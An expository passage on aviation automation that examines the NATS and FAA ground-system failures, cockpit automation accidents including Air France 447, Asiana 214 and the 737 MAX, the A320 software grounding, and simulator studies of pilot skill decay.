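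The cost of the extra staff is a weaker argument against them than it looks. At £10.75 million a year, they would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure of this size every seven to nine years, and the processor had failed once in its first five. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the processor would fail, and 200 people could not have prevented the whole loss. They would also have needed regular drills in a task they had to do for real once in five years. The stronger reason for the panel's conclusion is that better software would cost less. NATS filtered out similar plans almost immediately and corrected the code within 21 days.

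Those repairs protect against the fault that occurred, and the panel's main recommendations dealt with the next one. It asked NATS to:

- review its contingency arrangements, so that as much airspace capacity as possible survives a failure without limits on flights;
- review how it tests software, and explain which systems run diverse software and which do not;
- warn airlines and airports earlier, since some of them first heard of the problem from the media.

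The panel also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. The regulator, the CAA, looks mainly at safety when it decides which new systems to audit, so a backup that is safe but can handle little traffic could pass without much scrutiny. The panel asked the CAA to give more weight to how much capacity remains in a degraded mode.

### The American ground stop

The US failure occurred in the network that carries signals from radars and radio stations across the country to air traffic controllers. A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates it. On the afternoon of November 13, 2026, the network began receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), these attempts disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centers that handle high-altitude traffic. The disruption also spread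 to several of the facilities that guide aircraft around busy airports.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which holds departing flights on the ground. It did so "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Investigators traced the surplus data to El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new device at a radio station, and to a radar in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA then disabled the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers where the trouble began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar routers.

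About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying that crews and controllers used "well-known procedures" for such cases. Military, law enforcement and life-saving flights continued. Airlines and other operators canceled 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA noted that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 flights were delayed.

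A ground stop works because, with departures halted, the number of aircraft in the air falls with every landing. Few domestic flights last more than six hours. The people and equipment still working after a failure only have to handle the aircraft already in the air. The FAA therefore needed far less from its backup than a full afternoon's schedule would have demanded.

The British limits let some flights through, while the American order stopped almost all of them, probably because the two systems failed differently. NATS knew what it had lost and roughly how many updates its staff could enter by hand. The FAA faced intermittent gaps. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, described a rolling outage, which can affect control centers unpredictably. Without knowing which center will lose its radar next, managers can't calculate a safe number of departures.

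The 3,500 landings are reassuring, but they are not 3,500 separate tests of the backup, because they came from one event in which the same surviving radios and radars served many aircraft. A safe landing also does not show that a flight kept the required distance from other aircraft. The account of the landings comes from the FAA itself, whereas an outside panel examined the record in Britain.

### What started the flood

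Officials first blamed old equipment. By early December they and the companies involved had given several accounts of the cause, which overlap but do not agree:

- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber-optic cable, as Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported. It asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software.
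- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the newly installed device, said that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it and that another company makes the router that needs the change.
- Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee on December 1 that the cause was a "bad installation" on a faulty fiber line. Technicians had tried to install the device in October and failed. On November 13 a technician who did not know about the fault "forced it through", and the flood began on a backup copper line.
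- Duffy told a Senate panel the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, which created a loop of data, according to the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

Duffy also said that L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately and that the FAA should have supervised its contractor more closely. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation.

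According to all four accounts, the trouble began where new equipment joined an old network. Bedford called it a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. That resembles the British case, in which six attributes had to coincide. The government pointed out that 68 similar HPE devices had been installed without problems, but by the rule for clean trials, 68 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 25.

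The American failure was also a common-cause failure, on a larger scale. Each center has its own staff and computers, including ERAM's duplicate channels, but these could not replace radar and radio signals that did not arrive. According to Bedford, even the spare copper line made the failure worse by carrying the flood into the rest of the network.

### Old equipment and newer automation

Supporters of more automation can fairly object that the American ground stop is no evidence against newer automation, because the equipment that failed was old. The unstable network was a 1980s design that reserves a fixed slot on the line for each connection, while modern networks let packets of data share the line. The FAA attributed the instability to this network, not to its modernization program, and reported that none of the towers it had recently upgraded went down. The network also carried data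 without making decisions about aircraft, so its failure cannot show whether software that controlled traffic would be brittle.

The later findings weaken the first half of this objection. The old network had been running that afternoon until someone connected a new device to it, so age alone does not explain the failure. But because the failure occurred in the changeover, the findings are not evidence against an entirely new system, which might not have had the incompatibility.

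Age is a weaker explanation for the British failure. The panel did call the processor a legacy system, but NATS had installed it only five years earlier, and its hardware did not break. It failed because its recent software had a logic flaw that the backup shared. Even so, the lesson is more about how engineers build redundancy than how much work they automate, because a processor that had set aside the one bad flight plan would have needed almost no help from people.

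Software could also cut traffic by ordering a ground stop, perhaps sooner than people do, since NATS took more than two hours to ask for its first limits. Landing the aircraft already flying is harder. In both failures, controllers and onboard pilots did this together, and the controllers could still see and speak to most of the traffic. If software on the ground had been directing those aircraft over the network that failed in November, the flood could have cut off both the software and its instructions. A fully automated system would therefore need a way to land every airborne flight without the network.

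The risk from mixing old and new equipment remains until the FAA finishes replacing its network. According to Burke, the FAA has converted 3,700 connections from copper to fiber and has 1,500 left. On November 17, L3Harris suspended installation of the new HPE devices.

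## When cockpit automation fails or surprises the crew

In both ground failures, controllers could limit the problem by keeping new flights from taking off. When automation fails in the air, though, the aircraft keeps moving at several miles a minute, and the pilots have to control it while they work out what has gone wrong. In the accidents below, they had between half a minute and eleven minutes to do this.

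### From noticing to flying

Taking over from automation has four stages, and a crew can fail at any of them. The pilots must notice that something has changed. They must understand which mode is active and what the automation has stopped controlling. They must decide what to do, such as choosing another mode, flying by hand or breaking off the approach. Then one of them must fly accurately enough to carry out the decision. The stages overlap because someone must fly the aircraft while the pilots are still diagnosing the fault.

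Practice at hand flying mainly helps with the last stage. The middle two depend on cognitive flying skills, which means keeping track of position, planning the next step and diagnosing faults. Noticing depends heavily on cockpit design. An autopilot disconnect sets off an alarm, but a mode change may alter only a few letters on a screen.

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect or cannot explain. A common cause is mode confusion, in which a pilot thinks one mode is active when another is. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used one knob to set the descent in two different modes. A setting of 33 in one mode meant 3,300 feet per minute, while 3.3 in the other meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed. French investigators thought a mix-up of this kind probably led an Air Inter crew to fly into a mountain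 near Strasbourg in 1992.

Much of the early research on these surprises came from Nadine Sarter and David Woods. Their 1993 report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together several studies of how airline pilots use the flight management system. They surveyed 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and watched crews who were learning to fly it. They then put 20 pilots through a simulated flight with awkward tasks, such as getting out of the approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and explaining what would happen if one of those beams disappeared during an automatic landing.

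The pilots could make the system work in standard situations but had difficulty in unusual ones, especially when time was short. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not knowing how the modes interact, and some pilots did not realize that their knowledge had gaps. The survey relied on pilots' own accounts, and the experiment was small and used one aircraft type. This evidence can show that experienced pilots misunderstand their automation, but not how often this endangers a flight.

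Most of these surprises occurred without any equipment failure. More reliable equipment would not prevent those, and adding modes can create more. But this also supports full automation, because an aircraft with no pilot has nobody aboard to misread its modes. Some of these events belong to h, the term in the accident-rate formula for accidents that people cause, and would disappear along with the crew.

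### Air France 447: a flyable aircraft

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, but the ice affected them all within seconds, a common-cause failure.

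The autopilot and the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) switched off. The flight control computers also dropped into a fallback setting called alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. France's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the next four and a half minutes in the BEA's *Final Report* (2012):

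| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the aircraft did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Rolled to the right; the speed on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots | The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose |
| 11 seconds | Began to climb | The other pilot said they had lost the speeds, and soon asked his colleague several times to descend |
| 31 seconds | The left display showed a correct speed again | The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued |
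| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously | The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute; the stall warning stopped | The captain returned |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The stall warning started again | The pilot flying lowered the nose for a time |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hit the sea | |

The aircraft was easy to fly when the autopilot disconnected, and the turbulence was light. The BEA simulated the next 54 seconds without pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Instead, the pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

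The displays made diagnosis harder. The stall warning depended on valid readings of the angle of attack, and in the deep stall the computers rejected them, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still falling. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The flight director's bars also disappeared and came back several times, at one point in a mode aimed at a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. Later, with the stall warning sounding, they were still set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The investigators could not tell to what extent the pilot was following them.

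The BEA lists the loss of airspeed readings as the first cause. The other causes it lists are that the pilots' inappropriate control inputs destabilized the flight path, that the crew did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for that problem, and that nobody identified the stall. The procedure for lost airspeed calls for setting a known pitch and thrust by hand, which keeps an aircraft at a safe speed even when the displays show no airspeed.

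Manual skill, in both handling and diagnosis, was therefore a large part of this accident. The big, rapid inputs resemble those of Bainbridge's inexperienced operator, and the crew failed to diagnose a stall during 54 seconds of continuous warning. Ranaudo (2019), in *Startled*, attributes the confusion on the voice recording to the crew's inability to understand what was happening.

The accident is good evidence that this crew lacked practice, but weaker evidence that skills they once had were fading. The investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the thin air makes an aircraft respond differently. They could not easily have learned it at work either. The pilot flying had logged 191 hours in the three months before the accident, but with only eight takeoffs and seven landings, and cruise normally requires automatic altitude hold. The copilots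 therefore probably never had this skill to lose. Researchers have since tested how other crews handle lost airspeed in simulators.

A fully automated system could have held pitch and thrust for a minute, as the procedure required, and it would not have been startled. But its designers would have had to provide that response in advance, and the A330's designers had left that situation to the pilots.

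### Asiana 214: a mode that did not control speed

The Air France crew knew at once that their automation had stopped working, but the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 thought theirs was still working. On July 6, 2013, they were landing a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that gives vertical guidance to the runway was out of service, so they had to judge the descent themselves. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still learning the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot sitting behind.

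*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes the mode changes. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. That mode flies toward the altitude set on the panel, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

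HOLD exists for the pilots' convenience. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that on older models, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. In HOLD, they can adjust thrust by hand while the autothrottle stays engaged. The drawback is that the autothrottle appears ready to protect the speed when it isn't.

The crew nearly corrected the mistake by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on. But according to the NTSB, the two were never off at the same time on this approach, and Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice.

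At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were idling and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, much too fast. The crew should have abandoned the approach then, roughly half a minute before impact. At 90 feet, with the speed down to 110 knots, the instructor called "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward, but jet engines need several seconds to build thrust from idle. The aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

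The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally turning off automatic speed control, monitoring the speed inadequately and delaying the decision to go around. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had explained poorly. The airline argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even after the pilot put it in HOLD, according to GBH's *Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014). The two positions are compatible, because a crew should watch its airspeed on any approach, and a designer can still choose a mode that re-engages the autothrottle if the crew doesn't.

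Manual skill matters more clearly here than in the other accidents. A visual approach in good weather is routine, but the NTSB found that the captain had not been adequately trained to plan and fly one. It also found that Asiana's policy encouraged full use of automation and did not encourage hand flying on passenger flights. One of its four recommendations to the airline was to let pilots fly by hand more, both in training and in service. This directly links company policy to lack of practice, although the captain's unfamiliarity with the 777 makes it hard to say how much the policy contributed.

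The missing radio beam also limited what better automation could have done that day, because the 777 needs that beam to land itself. The crew's equipment could help with speed and path, but a pilot still had to fly the aircraft to the runway by eye.

### The 737 MAX: one bad sensor

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation steered the aircraft toward the ground. The MAX's engines are larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which would have made it handle differently at steep nose-up angles. To make it feel similar, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

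The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then passed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

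The crew could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, a step in an existing checklist for a stabilizer that moves by itself. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, used the switches with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and completed the trip. Their maintenance log entry was incomplete, as *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* notes, and mechanics did not fix the problem.

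After that crash, Boeing told airlines about the switches. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff, and the crew used the switches. But the engines were still near takeoff thrust, and by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer when its motor is off. They switched the power back on, apparently to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

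The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, lists nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, several of which concern the design. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted MCAS movement, and so judged a single sensor acceptable. The assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but proved wrong, partly because a real sensor failure set off several other alarms at once. The report also lists information missing from the manuals, a sensor-disagreement warning that did not work, and a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor.

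The last factor was the crew's performance, including manual handling, use of checklists and communication. The committee noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in the pilots' earlier training. American investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover its own crew's performance. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight survived the same fault, so better flying might have saved either aircraft.

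Even so, the 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence of poor design but only weak evidence of skill decay. The investigations did not establish that these pilots had lost, through disuse, a skill that could have saved them. Both crews were already flying by hand, and their main difficulty was that a system they knew little or nothing about kept undoing their inputs. A pilot in perfect practice would have faced the same false warnings and, at high speed, the same immovable trim wheel.

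AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reported that Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. The redesigned system also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Adding more sensors would not have fully solved the problem. In 2008, a Qantas A330 with three data units suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One unit had sent brief false spikes, and a limitation in the flight control software caused it to treat two of them, 1.2 seconds apart, as a genuine stall.

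The 737 MAX accidents are the clearest support for the argument that automation can be brittle. The designers had considered a wrong reading from one sensor, but the result was far worse than they had predicted. An aircraft with the original MCAS and no pilot would have been even worse off, since the only flight known to have survived the fault had people aboard who switched the system off.

### A shared fault in about 6,000 Airbuses

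In late 2025, regulators grounded much of the world's A320 fleet over a software fault before it caused any deaths. On October 30, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries (NTSB preliminary account, reproduced by NTSB Reports, 2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

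Investigators focused on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. EASA has tied the incident to a vulnerability that a software update introduced. Airbus (2025) said in a November 28 notice that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the new software apparently did not guard against this well enough. The update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

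EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The fix was mainly to return from software version L104 to the previous version, L103+. Airbus reported that by December 1, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the ban on L104 and also allows later approved versions. It describes the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

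The cause is less certain than the fix. EASA and the NTSB call the ELAC only a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB's January 2026 report is preliminary. *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by SIDC, a Belgian center that monitors the sun, reports that no burst of solar particles was under way on October 30 and that a cosmic ray from elsewhere is therefore more likely. Airbus reached the radiation explanation by ruling out other scenarios on a simulator. The software engineer Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function that no second channel checked, but calls this a guess.

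Every aircraft with L104 had the same weakness, but a stray particle strikes one aircraft at a time, so the fault was slow to appear and engineers had time to catch it after one event. A solar storm could remove that protection by causing more bit flips across the fleet on the same day. On November 11, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. Airlines were still flying with L104, and Airbus did not issue its alert until 17 days later.

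Pilots' manual skills had little to do with the outcome. The autopilot stayed on and restored the flight path within seconds, probably sooner than a startled pilot would have. The important backups were engineers on the ground who could trace the fault, an older software version that worked, and regulators willing to stop thousands of flights at a busy time of year. A fleet without pilots would need all of these, and its passengers would be as exposed to the first occurrence of a fault as JetBlue's were.

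### Do these accidents show that automation is dangerous?

These cases alone are a weak reason to distrust automation, because investigators write long reports about flights that end badly, not about a 777 whose pilot notices HOLD on the display and pushes the thrust levers forward. Airliners also spend nearly all of their cruise on autopilot, so almost any accident that starts there will involve automation, whether or not automation makes cruising more dangerous.

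Losing airspeed data does not always lead to an accident. As part of the Air France investigation, the BEA examined 13 other cases on A330s and A340s that had ended well. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and their altitude mostly varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. None of the crews carried out the official procedure, and four did not recognize the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most held a normal cruise attitude or descended gently.

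The BEA also compared accounts from crews in 17 such events, two of which were among the 13. In total, crews survived 28 of 29 different events, or about 97 percent. The true share is probably higher, since some uneventful recoveries are never reported. A reader who knew only about Flight 447 would overestimate the danger of losing the autopilot and underestimate pilots. Still, 3 percent is an alarming failure rate for a fault that the crew could have survived by holding the aircraft steady.

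Accident reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevented. Olson, reviewing research on airliner cockpits for the US Air Force's Air University, credits automation with better safety and efficiency but blames it for mode confusion, omissions and surprises. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said when he presented the Asiana findings that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but that automation had made aviation safer, as Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014) reported. Measuring how much safer requires accident rates across all flights, and those rates alone cannot separate the effect of automation from that of better engines, weather forecasts and training.

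The objection that accidents are a selected sample is weaker for the 737 MAX. Two aircraft from a fleet of fewer than 400 crashed within five months from the same fault, too many to blame on bad luck in an otherwise sound design. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime. That estimate covered all the fleet's flights, including those that would land safely. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash.

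## What pilots lose when automation does the flying

Accident investigators can seldom tell whether a crew that flew badly once flew well. To look for skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, researchers put working pilots in simulators, switch off the automation and score their performance. Most airline pilots can still steer by hand, though less precisely if they rarely land. They have more trouble keeping track of where they are, remembering the next step and deciding which instrument to believe.

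It is harder to tell how much of this the automation caused. Most of the studies test each pilot only once, so they measure current skill, and readers have to infer the decline.

### Hands forget slowly, procedures quickly

The basic finding dates from an experiment on forgetting that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971. They taught two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, stopped all practice for four months and then tested everyone again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that hand-eye skills, meaning scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well, but cognitive flying skills, including the recall of procedures, declined significantly.

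The amount of original training mattered too. According to *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, a group given ten training trials always did better than a group given five. Emergency procedures were among the things people forgot most.

Later experiments found that skills faded in the same order but at different times. In 1972 Sitterley and Berge had people fly a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit and handle emergencies, then tested them again after gaps of one to six months. Control of the vehicle declined only moderately for about three months, but performance on procedures fell sharply after one month and again at four.

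A plausible reason is that pilots can see their steering errors. A pilot who drifts off course sees a needle move and steers back, getting a little practice with every correction, but one who forgets a step in a procedure may see nothing until the step matters.

People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Another review that Gawron cites found that people usually regained their old standard in less than half the trials they had first needed. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots whose flying had slipped needed about 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again. Such retraining is quick, but it has to happen before an emergency, since a crew may have only minutes to respond. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five.

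In these experiments, people mostly stopped practicing altogether, whereas airline pilots keep flying. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had logged an average of 623 hours in the past year, most of it with automation in charge. Many airlines let pilots practice by occasionally switching off the automation. Standard procedure also requires crews to check the automation's work, for instance by estimating for themselves where the descent should begin. If that checking counts as practice, it should preserve cognitive skills, but those skills should fade in pilots who set up the automation and stop following it.

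### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues recruited seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In the simulator they flew to Memphis, an airport that most of them had never used. A copilot working with the researchers did any task the pilot delegated but did not give advice or point out problems.

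To test hand-eye skills, the researchers left the route in the flight management computer and removed the other automation in stages. With full automation, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle flew the route. With partial automation, the pilot steered by following the flight director while the autothrottle controlled speed. With raw data, the pilot steered without the flight director and controlled speed by hand. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale.

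Hand control was mostly intact. On the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 with partial automation and 7 on raw data, differences that could easily be due to chance. They almost never left their course. On the final approach, a few drifted off the runway's radio beams, but they noticed quickly and correctly broke off the landing. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the automation switched off, but the amount of recent practice pilots reported made no detectable difference to their scores.

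The one clear difference is hard to explain by lost hand-flying skills alone. In the climb away from an abandoned landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets with partial automation and only 2 of 32 on raw data. Casner and colleagues thought the busy climb had overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control. For the arrival, they suspected a problem with how the autothrottle works without the autopilot, or with pilots' understanding of it. The crew of Asiana 214 had the same combination when their plane lost airspeed.

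Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to use VORs, radio beacons on the ground that crews once followed one after another. All 16 had learned this early in their careers, and none still practiced it. Fifteen could tune the beacon and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment works. The errors came later, in the parts of the task that depend on thinking ahead:

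- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then never descended to it.
- Four failed to set the course for the final approach, and the same four passed at least two nautical miles to the side of the point where they had to decide whether to land.
- Three others announced that point three miles or more too early or too late.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
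- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot of the 16 made none of the errors on the researchers' list.

An airliner rarely loses its flight computer and its map display together, so few crews will have to navigate without either. But the habit that broke down was checking the chart, working out the aircraft's position and preparing the next step, and crews need that habit after many other kinds of failure.

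The researchers then made instruments fail. They secretly disabled the system that warns the crew of such faults, so pilots had to spot the faults themselves. In one test the pilot's altimeter lagged, and in another the heading indicator gave a skewed reading, while other instruments stayed correct. In the last test they blocked the tubes that measure air pressure, which made every airspeed display wrong.

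| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to deal with it. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did 7 of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning shook the control column. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other half set off between 4 and 13.

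This result looks much worse than the record of real flights, since the French investigators found that 13 other crews who lost their airspeed readings all stayed within safe limits. Conditions in the simulator were harsher because the copilot kept quiet, the warning system was off, and all the displays were wrong, which left the pilots with nothing reliable to compare them with. The 15 of 16 figure is a poor estimate of what crews do on real flights. It is better evidence of the order in which things go wrong, because nearly all the pilots saw the problem but many could not act on it correctly.

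Pilots who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar faults, which would not prepare pilots for others.

### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20 percent of their answers with full automation, 12 percent with partial automation and 7 percent on raw data. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that a companion study from the same sessions found that pilots' minds wandered in uneventful periods, although designers had meant the automation to free them to plan ahead.

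Wandering thoughts were linked with errors of thinking but had no measurable link with errors of hand control. Pilots who reported more of these thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading was false (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who habitually let their minds drift while the automation flies get less practice at following a flight, and so lose the skill.

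The inference is reasonable, but the data allow other explanations. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation behind the 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers recorded pilots' thoughts during one day in a simulator, not over years of work. A tired or less able pilot might both drift more and make more errors, without one causing the other. Even if drifting does cause errors, it is not obvious how to prevent it, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

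### Why other researchers found weaker hand control

Several other teams tested pilots on raw data and were less reassured about their manual flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 US airline pilots to fly five maneuvers without autothrottle, flight director or map. A check pilot graded each maneuver from 1 to 5, where 4 meets the standard for an airline pilot's license and 3 is the basic level for flying on instruments. Average grades ranged from less than 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern to wait) to 3.2 for takeoff.

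In Germany, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 with 30 short-haul first officers on the A320, two groups chosen to be very different, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. Each pilot broke off an approach, lost the autopilot and flight director, and then had to land by hand, following the runway's radio beams. Seven captains and two first officers strayed further than a licensing test allows.

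If the two groups were equally able, chance alone would put the captains this far behind about one time in 20, so the count of failures is only moderately strong evidence. The captains' errors in holding the beams are stronger evidence, because they were on average more than twice as large. But the captains were also 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy.

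In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had similarly reported in 2009 and 2010 that flying in the weeks before the test influenced manual performance more than total career hours.

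Casner and colleagues found that pilots of a long-haul aircraft had mostly kept their manual control skills, while other studies found these skills weak, especially in long-haul pilots. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies tested pilots.

| Study | Pilots | Task | What counted as poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers, all on the Boeing 747-400 | Follow a route stored in the flight computer | More than 10 knots or 300 feet off, or the course needle at the end of its scale |
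| Gillen | 30, from narrow and wide airliners | Takeoff, engine failure, holding, approach and missed approach, without a map | A check pilot's grade below 4 |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57, almost all assigned by their airline | Approach and landing by hand during a night session | More than one dot off the beam at any moment |
| *Flying the Needles* | 126, selected at random | Approach by hand on raw data | No pass mark; average distance from the beam |

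The tasks differed in how much thinking they required. A pilot holding without a map has to picture the aircraft's position and plan each turn, so the lowest grade in Gillen's study, which was for holding, probably reflects cognitive skills as well as hand control. Casner and colleagues separated these skills by leaving the route in the computer when they tested hand control.

The standards also differed. One dot on the display is about half of the needle's full swing, so a pilot could pass in one study and fail in another with the same flying. A rating of 3 in Gillen's study means minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. A pilot at that level would probably land safely but fail a license test, so "mostly intact" and "below standard" can describe the same performance.

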